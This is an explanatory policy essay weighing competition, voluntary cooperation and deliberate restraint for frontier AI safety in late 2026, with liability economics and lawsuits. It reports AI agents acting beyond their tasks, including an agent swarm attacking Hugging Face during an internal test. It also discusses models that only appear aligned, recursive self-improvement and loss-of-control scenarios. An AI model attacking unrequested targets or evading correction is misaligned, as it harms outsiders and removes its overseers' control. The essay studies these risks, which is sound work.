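# Can competition and voluntary cooperation manage frontier AI risk, or is deliberate restraint needed?

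## What is in dispute and who argues what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In late 2026 these were chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their systems increasingly work as agents, which take a long series of steps on real computers to reach a goal set by a user, sometimes alongside many other agents and with nobody checking each step. Between September and December 2026 the people who run these companies argued in public about how to keep such systems safe. Some think customers, lawsuits and each company's own judgement will keep them safe. Others, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, think developers have to slow down deliberately, and that one company cannot slow down much on its own.

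Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. But developers and users may want different things, and either may want something that hurts a third party. Harm to people who neither sell nor buy a product is called external harm, and much of the economic side of the dispute is about it.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. It means much more than an agent "going rogue", which Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains as an AI acting beyond the task somebody gave it. An engineer can still switch off a rogue agent. Agents had already gone rogue by July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed cases.

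Recursive self-improvement is AI systems building their own, more capable successors. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, there is less time to check each model even as models get harder to check. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that this process has drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so he is writing partly as an insider.

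### Three routes to safety

Market discipline is pressure towards safety that comes from customers, investors, insurers, recruits and lawsuits. Nobody has to coordinate anything for it to work.

Voluntary cooperation covers the promises, shared standards and information exchanges that companies take up without a law requiring them to. It includes safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. It also includes the accord that the leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, describe as a voluntary promise to "self-police". Dialogue between governments works in much the same way as long as it produces understandings and no enforceable duties. For example, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting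 AI incidents, a move that Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Restraint means deliberately delaying, limiting or stopping the development or release of more capable systems. It ranges from a single company's choice, to a limit agreed among companies, to a limit set by law. Much of the disagreement in 2026 was between people who had different parts of this range in mind. Meta, for example, chose to delay its agent Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, mentions two bills before Congress that illustrate the legal end of the range. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working means of suspending or shutting down their systems, which only prepares for restraint. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would limit the development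 of superintelligence, AI beyond human ability.

Most of the argument concerned pacing, the form of restraint that slows the growth of capabilities without halting it. Jasmine Wang coined the term at OpenAI, and 394 employees there signed a petition titled Pacing the Frontier, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them.

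Hardly anyone disputes that a company should pause when it notices that its own product is unsafe. Even Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and the most outspoken opponent of a slowdown, told a conference that such a company should stop and fix the product, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). The camps disagree about whether one company's caution is enough when its rivals are free not to follow its example.

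### The split of September 2026

Early in September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Amodei published an essay making the case for pacing. Amodei argued for acting now because self-improvement had begun and because, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack (the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident). Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposes starting with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company, followed by coordination among companies and then among states.

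Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, replied on 15 September in a post on X. Zuckerberg (2026) argues that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so labs have a "strong natural incentive" to make models more aligned, and a lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. Liability is a further incentive, since a company can expect to pay for harm its model causes. Meta had delayed Muse without first asking other labs to do the same. Zuckerberg adds that outside evaluation is good practice that any lab can adopt, and that labs should commit most of their computing power to serving people rather than to a race for recursive self-improvement. This last proposal is also a fairly demanding form of restraint, though each company would adopt it alone and nobody would check.

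Huang made the case more bluntly on the same day at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, telling the audience, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Huang argued that market forces were already there and that the choice between speed and safety was a false one. Huang's tone had hardened over a few weeks. In August, Huang had advised labs that felt out of control to pace themselves. By 19 September, Huang was telling CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

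The two mechanisms in Zuckerberg's post, customer pressure and liability, address different harms. Customers will punish an agent that disobeys them, but they have much less reason to punish one that obeys them at a stranger's expense, and they never see a model that a company uses only in-house. The stranger has to rely on liability, which applies only after the harm has happened and only if a court can trace it. In a passage of his November essay quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with a safety law, but that liability cannot ensure safety without regulation.

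Amodei also takes market pressure seriously. Anthropic was founded as a bet on a race to the top, in which one developer's safety practices push rivals to match them, rather than a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety work because its rivals might. According to the November essay, Amodei asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Both camps therefore believe in market discipline, but they disagree about whether it is strong enough at the present pace of AI development. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who favours stricter limits, objects that Anthropic's approach also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, though Amodei says a company need not be in the lead to raise others' standards. Mowshowitz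 also thinks the standards at the "top" are still far too low.

Several other leaders backed pacing within days, but in different forms, according to statements collected in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to stay rapid but thinks it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had endorsed mandatory national safety requirements and working with other labs whether or not governments helped. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He also doubts that officials can judge whether a model is fit for release, and had suggested over the summer that competitors review each other's models for a week or two, since they have every reason to find fault. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. He has proposed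 a standards body, probably funded by industry, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but objected to the list of companies, saying that a handful of firms must not control the effort and that it needs other countries, other fields and universities.

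Whether to slow AI development and who gets to decide are separate questions. Someone can want a slowdown but distrust governments, as Musk does, or want government rules that would not slow development much.

### Critics who trust neither camp

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, is concerned with the second question in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and thinks Amodei's worry is sincere. But he objects that every proposal in the September essay also benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and was not worried enough to postpone the sale.

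Karpf's best argument is that pay will undermine the independence of evaluators placed inside AI companies. Amodei cites bank supervisors, who work among a bank's employees, as a precedent, but they are there because the government requires it and can levy heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Without government backing, Karpf argues, evaluators paid a fifth of that will end up applying for the jobs of the people they watch, and evaluators paid the same will get their money from funders with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf wrote this before Amodei's second essay, which asks for a legal mandate and so answers part of the objection. The question of who pays the evaluators remains, because a law can require inspectors and still let the inspected company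 hire them.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on his experience as a regulator to reach a similar view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Wheeler and Blair Levin make the economic argument in an earlier Brookings essay, *With AI we need both competition and safety*. They argue that without enforceable standards for everybody, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the costs. As their title suggests, they would keep the competition. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also want a statute, and they look for a course between pure self-regulation and strict government approval of each powerful system before release. None of these writers calls for a slowdown, although such rules might cause one.

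Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, rejects the terms of the debate. She argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich.

### Positions by December

Meta's position, or at least its emphasis, shifted in November. On the 22nd, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Giella reports that Wang urged the industry to leave the "default path" and rejected any "handover" of society to AI. When pressed, Wang pointed to Meta's internal safety process and to Zuckerberg's call for all labs to put most of their computing power into serving users.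 Meta therefore agrees with Anthropic about much of the danger but still proposes that each company deal with it alone.

On 30 November, several statements came out within hours of each other. Amodei asked Congress for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a power for government to block training or release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) reports in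 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind. Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

In their memo, Altman and Brockman warn that even perfectly aligned AI, if it is vastly beyond human understanding, "may also be beyond our control". This warning matters more to the dispute with Zuckerberg than any of the mechanisms in the memo. If it is right, customers could get exactly the obedient agents that Zuckerberg expects them to demand, and the control problem would remain.

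The same day, Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, disagreed and called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it regulates. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big lab can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen counter with the long-standing worry that small models, which anyone can download and alter, carry dangers of their own. Much depends on how a law is drafted, since one that covered only the few largest developers would not affect the businesses Sacks has in mind. VandeHei and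 Allen also point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

Nearly everyone quoted here has money at stake.

| Speaker | Commercial interest |
|---|---|
| Huang (Nvidia) | Sells the chips on which developers train and run models; slower training would probably mean fewer orders |
| Zuckerberg and Wang (Meta) | Launched a consumer agent in September; a limit on self-improvement research might cost Meta less than its rivals, a pace set by those rivals might cost it more |
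| Amodei (Anthropic) | Was preparing a share sale in September; already does much of what the law would require of others |
| Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) | Bore the cost of a pause; shared limits would put a similar cost on competitors |
| Musk (xAI) | Mutual testing would give each company an early look at its rivals' models |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Its parent, Alphabet, can fund a standards body and heavy testing more easily than a small firm can |
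| Nadella and Suleyman (Microsoft) | Sells products built on other companies' models as well as its own; gains from a seat at the table |
| Sacks | Comes from venture capital, which finances the start-ups that fixed costs would hit hardest |

Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports Huang's claim that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must have ulterior reasons. Some may, but Huang sells chips, so his view that nobody should slow down is open to the same suspicion. Karpf and Wheeler have no competing AI product, although Wheeler, as a former regulator who favours regulation, is not wholly disinterested either. These interests are a good reason to check each claim against evidence, but not to assume it is false.

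### Can a warning cause what it warns of?

Another argument, not tied to either camp, is that warnings about losing control of AI make that outcome more likely. People use it to make two quite different claims, and evidence for one has almost no bearing on the other.

One claim is that warnings about dangerous AI can help cause the behaviour they describe. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including decades of fiction, forecasts and research papers in which AI systems deceive their makers and seize power. Developers then train the model to play the part of an AI assistant, and if it has learned from those texts that AIs behave this way, it may do the same. Suleyman makes a related complaint, that treating Anthropic's Claude as a person amplifies the risks. But that concerns how a company shapes and describes its own model, and it could be true even if gloomy text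 on the web had no effect.

The other claim is about how people and states react to predictions of superintelligence. Developers who think it will arrive whatever they do may conclude that they should build it first. A government that hears of a machine able to dominate the world may want to own it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling, and Wang similarly attacks the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, worries that claims of extreme danger serve to justify an extreme concentration of power. O'Sullivan (2025), writing from outside the industry in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

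Amodei can hold this view and still issue warnings without contradicting himself, because his warnings are conditional. Telling people that carelessness leads to disaster encourages them to take precautions, whereas telling them that disaster is certain discourages precautions. Audiences may not notice the difference. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports Huang's complaint that predictions of doom "are hurtful". This complaint is weaker than either claim, because someone who puts the risk at zero can think that the warnings do damage, but can hardly think that they bring the disaster closer.

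### What each claim predicts

If Zuckerberg and Huang are right, buyers can tell which systems are safer and will switch to them or pay more for them. Their view also predicts that companies will lose customers, staff or investors after bad incidents, that safety work will hold steady or grow as competition increases, and that companies will hold back dangerous models without being asked when the likely victims are outsiders. The last prediction is the hard test, because both sides expect the market to remove products that fail their own users, such as an agent that shops badly for its owner.

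People who argue that voluntary cooperation can manage frontier AI risk have to expect companies to keep their promises even when doing so is expensive and outsiders cannot easily check. They also have to expect that companies that sign voluntary commitments will behave differently from those that do not, and that talks between governments will lead to commitments each side can verify.

The case for restraint depends on two predictions and could fail on either. The first is that without a common limit, cautious developers will lose ground to careless ones, and safety work will shrink as the race tightens. The second is that under a common limit, developers will use the extra time to make systems safer, and rivals outside the agreement will not simply close the gap. Amodei expects that even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk,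 if developers spent that time on alignment. Sacks's objection can also be tested, because if he is right, small developers will drop out under such rules and the largest will gain.

If warnings about AI are self-fulfilling through training, a model trained on more text about treacherous AI should behave worse than an otherwise identical one, removing that text or outweighing it with other text should help, and the difference should survive the later training developers give a model before release. If they are self-fulfilling through human reactions, prominent warnings should bring new money, competitors and state programmes into the race. This second claim is harder to establish, because many of these would have come anyway, and the same warnings may also have led to precautions that have to be weighed against the harm.

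## Economic theory: when competition produces safety

If a kettle gives its owner electric shocks, the owner buys another brand next time and warns the neighbours, and the maker fixes the design or loses sales. This happens without anyone organising it because the owner can see the harm, knows who made the kettle and is the person who gets hurt, and because the maker can afford the damages if the owner sues. Zuckerberg and Huang expect much the same to happen with AI agents, and they are probably right about some of the harm AI can do. But each kind of market pressure depends on particular conditions, and those conditions tend to fail for the worst outcomes.

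### What customers can punish

Customers only punish harm that they notice and that falls on them. In *The Future is for Everyone*, his manifesto of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg redefines alignment to fit this limit, calling an agent aligned if it shares the goals of its user rather than those of the company that built it. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it works against their interests, so a company that wants billions of users has to solve alignment first. He also infers alignment from wide use, writing that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, then "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

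It is reasonable to expect unsafe agents to lose users, since an agent that leaks its owner's email is a bad product and the owner may find out. But wide adoption doesn't show that an agent is safe. An agent that handles a million errands well and does something terrible in one rare situation looks, to nearly all of its users, like an agent that is always safe. Billions of people also adopted Facebook and Instagram, yet Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, notes in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Meta is now officially a public nuisance in New Mexico because of the dangers its platforms pose to children.

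Even well-informed customers have little reason to punish a company for harming other people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think nobody can build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, give two examples of companies that cut corners and stayed competitive (*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about a flaw in the 737 MAX and played it down, and two crashes killed 346 people. The market failed for different reasons in the two cases. Volkswagen's drivers got the car they wanted while everyone else breathed the exhaust. Boeing's passengers bore the harm themselves but couldn't see it coming. Both companies paid heavily afterwards, but they are still very large.

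Customers also have no influence over in-house models, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The customer argument therefore fails in the scenario Zuckerberg himself calls the most dangerous, in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Courts can address harm that customers ignore, because injured people who aren't customers can sue. In theory, a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has exactly the right incentive to prevent it. But this works only if someone can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay.

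Economists call a company judgment-proof if a court could order it to pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Because the utility counts only the $100 million it stands to lose, it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

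In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of the care a company takes, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*, which means adding care until the last dollar spent on it reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. But a company with assets *y* smaller than *L* can't lose more than *y*, so if it cares only about its average outcome, it will minimise *x + p(x)y* and take too little care, or none if its assets are small enough.

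Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the developer's expected liability is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Liability alone therefore justifies only a twentieth of the worthwhile safety spending. If the possible damage doubled to $40 trillion, the developer's expected liability wouldn't change. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, makes the same point in Noema about a system that kills a million people: once the damages exceed what the company can pay, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

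A judgment-proof firm will still buy cheap precautions. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose among three safety regimes. Under strict liability, his figures give these totals, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
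|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but the developer does best with the basic one.

Both Shavell and Ramakrishnan think this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking reasonable care then removes the company's liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. If courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer could escape all liability for $50 million, less than the $60 million total for the basic regime. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, compliance would cost $200 million, and the developer would do better to stay with the basic regime and risk losing in court.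 Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt either of the better regimes. On his numbers, however, the incentive is never large enough to justify the cost of the comprehensive regime, unless the developer also worries about its reputation or cares about something besides money.

Negligence law also has less influence on whether a company builds a dangerous system at all, which is the decision that pacing concerns. In Shavell's model, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to consider whether to do the activity in the first place. Weil argues that this leaves a gap for AI, because some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, and a court can't fault a company for omitting a precaution that doesn't exist. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself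 as careless, as English and American courts have long been able to do with a cricket ground or a drug that is too dangerous to use. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpreventable, a defence that would raise the question of why it released the model. Treating the release as careless seems right for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, but it is less clear that a jury could decide whether a training run was worth a 0.1% chance of disaster.

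### Repairs and their limits

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes that could not feasibly be compensated, and proposes punitive damages that make companies pay for the risk of such catastrophes before they happen. If an AI system caused a modest, compensable harm in a way that showed it could have done something far worse, the court would add a penalty for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

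In the stylised example, the firm could not pay $19 trillion of the $20 trillion in damages. With a 0.1% chance of disaster, the missing expected liability is $19 billion. If a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, a penalty of $190 billion per near miss would make up the difference, and the firm could pay it. If the chance is only 1%, the penalty would have to be $1.9 trillion, which exceeds the $1 trillion the firm can pay and leaves it judgment-proof again. The scheme can therefore work fully only if near misses are at least nineteen times as likely as the disaster. Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, likelier ones. An AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction might not produce any near misses.

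Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a problem and suggests that penalties should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk, so that a company gains most by reducing both. This is sensible in theory, but courts would have to estimate a correlation that researchers can't yet measure. They would also have to change the purpose of punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that American law generally reserves them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others' rights.

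Weil would combine these penalties with strict liability and compulsory insurance, and would require more cover as a model's capabilities become more dangerous, according to the summary of his talk in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The insurance has to be compulsory because judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. In the stylised example, 95% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the firm would never bear.

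Insurance makes companies safer only if the insurer can tell how careful they are. In Shavell's (2005) model, from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compulsory full cover leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care and set premiums accordingly. If insurers can't observe it, fully insured companies take no care at all, which is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured company fears losing its own assets. Some precautions at an AI company are easy to inspect, such as locks on a data centre, but an insurer would struggle to judge whether a training process has produced a model that only appears to be aligned. Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and it's hard to see who could pay a $20 trillion claim. Shavell also considers requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets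 before they may take part in a risky activity, but this can exclude firms that would have behaved responsibly, and no company could meet a minimum of $20 trillion.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market in regulation. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the outcome, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed. The attraction is that private regulators could pay for technical staff and change their methods faster than a ministry can.

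Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the companies they watch also applies here, since developers will prefer a lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice leniency from the results. That could work for frequent accidents, like collisions between self-driving cars. But suppose the target is a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to 0.5%. The lax regulator would have about a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with 99% for one that met the target. So the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to hire.

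Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is to liability in general. A company that tests for a danger and finds it has created evidence that it knew about the danger, which plaintiffs can use to seek punitive damages. Liability therefore gives companies a reason not to look. Every industry that sells dangerous products has this problem, but it matters more in AI because so much of the expertise needed to find the dangers is inside a few companies. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might race faster, since it has little left to lose and a breakthrough might save it. Legislatures could counter some of this by making directors personally liable, or by raising damages for companies that failed to hire independent investigators. Ramakrishnan thinks such measures deserve consideration but expects them to fall short, and he wants outsiders to have legal power to check companies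 before any harm occurs. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Zuckerberg's claim that labs face "significant liability" was true by late 2026 for at least some kinds of harm. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also faces more than a dozen private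 suits.

In the same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). This is roughly what the liability argument predicts, though the pressure came from a regulator using its existing powers.

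Most of these cases involve chatbot users and people close to them. The victims are identifiable, the conversations leave a written record and the companies can pay. In theory, liability should work under these conditions, but the cases don't show that it would work for an attack by a swarm of agents on thousands of strangers' computers. Lawsuits can also reveal a company's internal decisions. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

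Only the suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November aims directly at preventing catastrophe. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that they rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. If the suit succeeded, a court would impose restraint, whereas Zuckerberg describes companies taking care because they expect to pay damages. The suit also illustrates Ramakrishnan's objection, since executives who spoke openly about the danger have given the plaintiffs evidence, and their lawyers may advise them to say less next time.

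### Safety through a balance of power

Zuckerberg's manifesto also argues that competition would produce safety without relying on customers or courts, because many people and institutions with competing interests, each with a powerful AI, would keep one another in check. People disagree about values, it argues, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, and waiting for a company to perfect one is a mistake. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. One person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to find and fix the holes.

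On misuse, Zuckerberg argues that society has always let people own tools that can do harm, while making sure that the police and military have better ones. He wants labs to give the government early versions of models during training, so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. For biological weapons, he would put more effort into controlling physical materials than knowledge, speed up the development of cures, and adjust if harmful cases appear. He warns that a policy that slows American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, but he accepts that taking more time over new risks may be safer when American labs are further ahead.

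Kobe Yank-Jacobs replies in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that wide access arms attackers as well as defenders, and adds that Meta praises decentralisation while being one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power. The lawyer analogy works because two lawyers argue the same case in front of a judge. But a person who releases an engineered virus doesn't have to defeat anyone else's AI first, and the defenders' AI has to design a vaccine that factories then have to make. Waiting for harmful examples makes sense only if the early ones are small, and Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic.

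Zuckerberg has a better case on cybersecurity. Defenders can run a capable model on their own code and fix the flaws it finds, and Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its systems after the attack. Ramakrishnan also thinks releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might sometimes help defenders more than attackers, though he calls the overall effect an open empirical question. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with the argument for open and decentralised AI but considers Zuckerberg the last person to trust with it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute rejects the argument, and told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment" and that governments should bring about a pause.

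The argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg writes that any lab that doesn't give its AI a substantial share of its computing power for improving itself "will inherently fall behind", and that a self-improving system might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt. At that rate, a lab with about 1% of the world's computing power would have more effective capacity than everyone else combined, ending the balance between labs. Zuckerberg's solution is for several labs to put enough into self-improvement to keep up with each other while committing most of their capacity to serving people. But if falling behind is as serious as he says, each lab has a strong incentive to move capacity from its users to self-improvement, so his solution relies on labs voluntarily holding back from a race to the bottom.

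### Recruits, reputation and the race to the top

Market pressure can discourage a company from harming outsiders if some of the people it depends on care about those outsiders. Recruits are the most promising source of this pressure. Leading AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom understand the risks better than customers do. They can apply pressure even if they aren't potential victims, as long as they prefer to work for responsible companies and can tell which ones are.

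Amodei's account of the race to the top depends on recruits telling the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that the other companies respond "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly. He also expects companies to adopt safety techniques that others publish. When companies publish detailed analyses of the risks, he expects the public to oversee AI better.

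The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way or count the ones that didn't. In theory, rivals will copy practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a policy or a safety technique. Delaying a powerful model for a year is just as visible, but a company that did so could lose its position, and a rival might reasonably decide to lose a few recruits instead. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed a statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development. Newton presents this as evidence that people further from top management see more need for caution. The appeal to government also suggests that these employees didn't expect pressure on their own employers to be enough.

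Press coverage works in a similar way, and may be a stronger deterrent than damages. Ramakrishnan quotes Brian Fitzpatrick's *The Conservative Case for Class Actions* (2019), which says a number of empirical studies have found that the reputational risk of a lawsuit deters companies more effectively than the money they might lose. This would help with the judgment-proof problem for ordinary accidents, because a company can lose its reputation long before it runs out of assets. But it depends on journalists finding out what happened, and a company that has already gone bankrupt has no reputation left to protect.

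Amodei admits to "a real tension" in his strategy. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because it can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record vindicates the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. Yank-Jacobs sees a threat from less cautious rivals. Meta's newest model, Muse Wonder, ranks among the most capable, and if a rival that strong gains ground by putting speed ahead of safeguards, companies with higher standards may fall behind. They would then have less influence over everyone else's standards and more reason to hurry.

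## Models and simulation games of a development race

A lab that wants to spend another six months testing a model may decide against it if a rival could release first, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Game theory is the study of such decisions, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Since at least 2013, researchers have used it to study when AI developers would cut corners even though all would prefer not to. More recently, a few have observed how people behave in simulated races.

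### A race between two labs

Suppose two equally skilled labs race to build a much more capable system, and winning is worth 100. Each lab chooses to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. A careful winner causes a disaster 1% of the time and a fast winner 10% of the time. A fast lab beats a careful one in 80% of races, and if both labs make the same choice, each wins half the time. If there is a disaster, each lab loses *D*, whichever lab caused it, and the winner also loses the prize.

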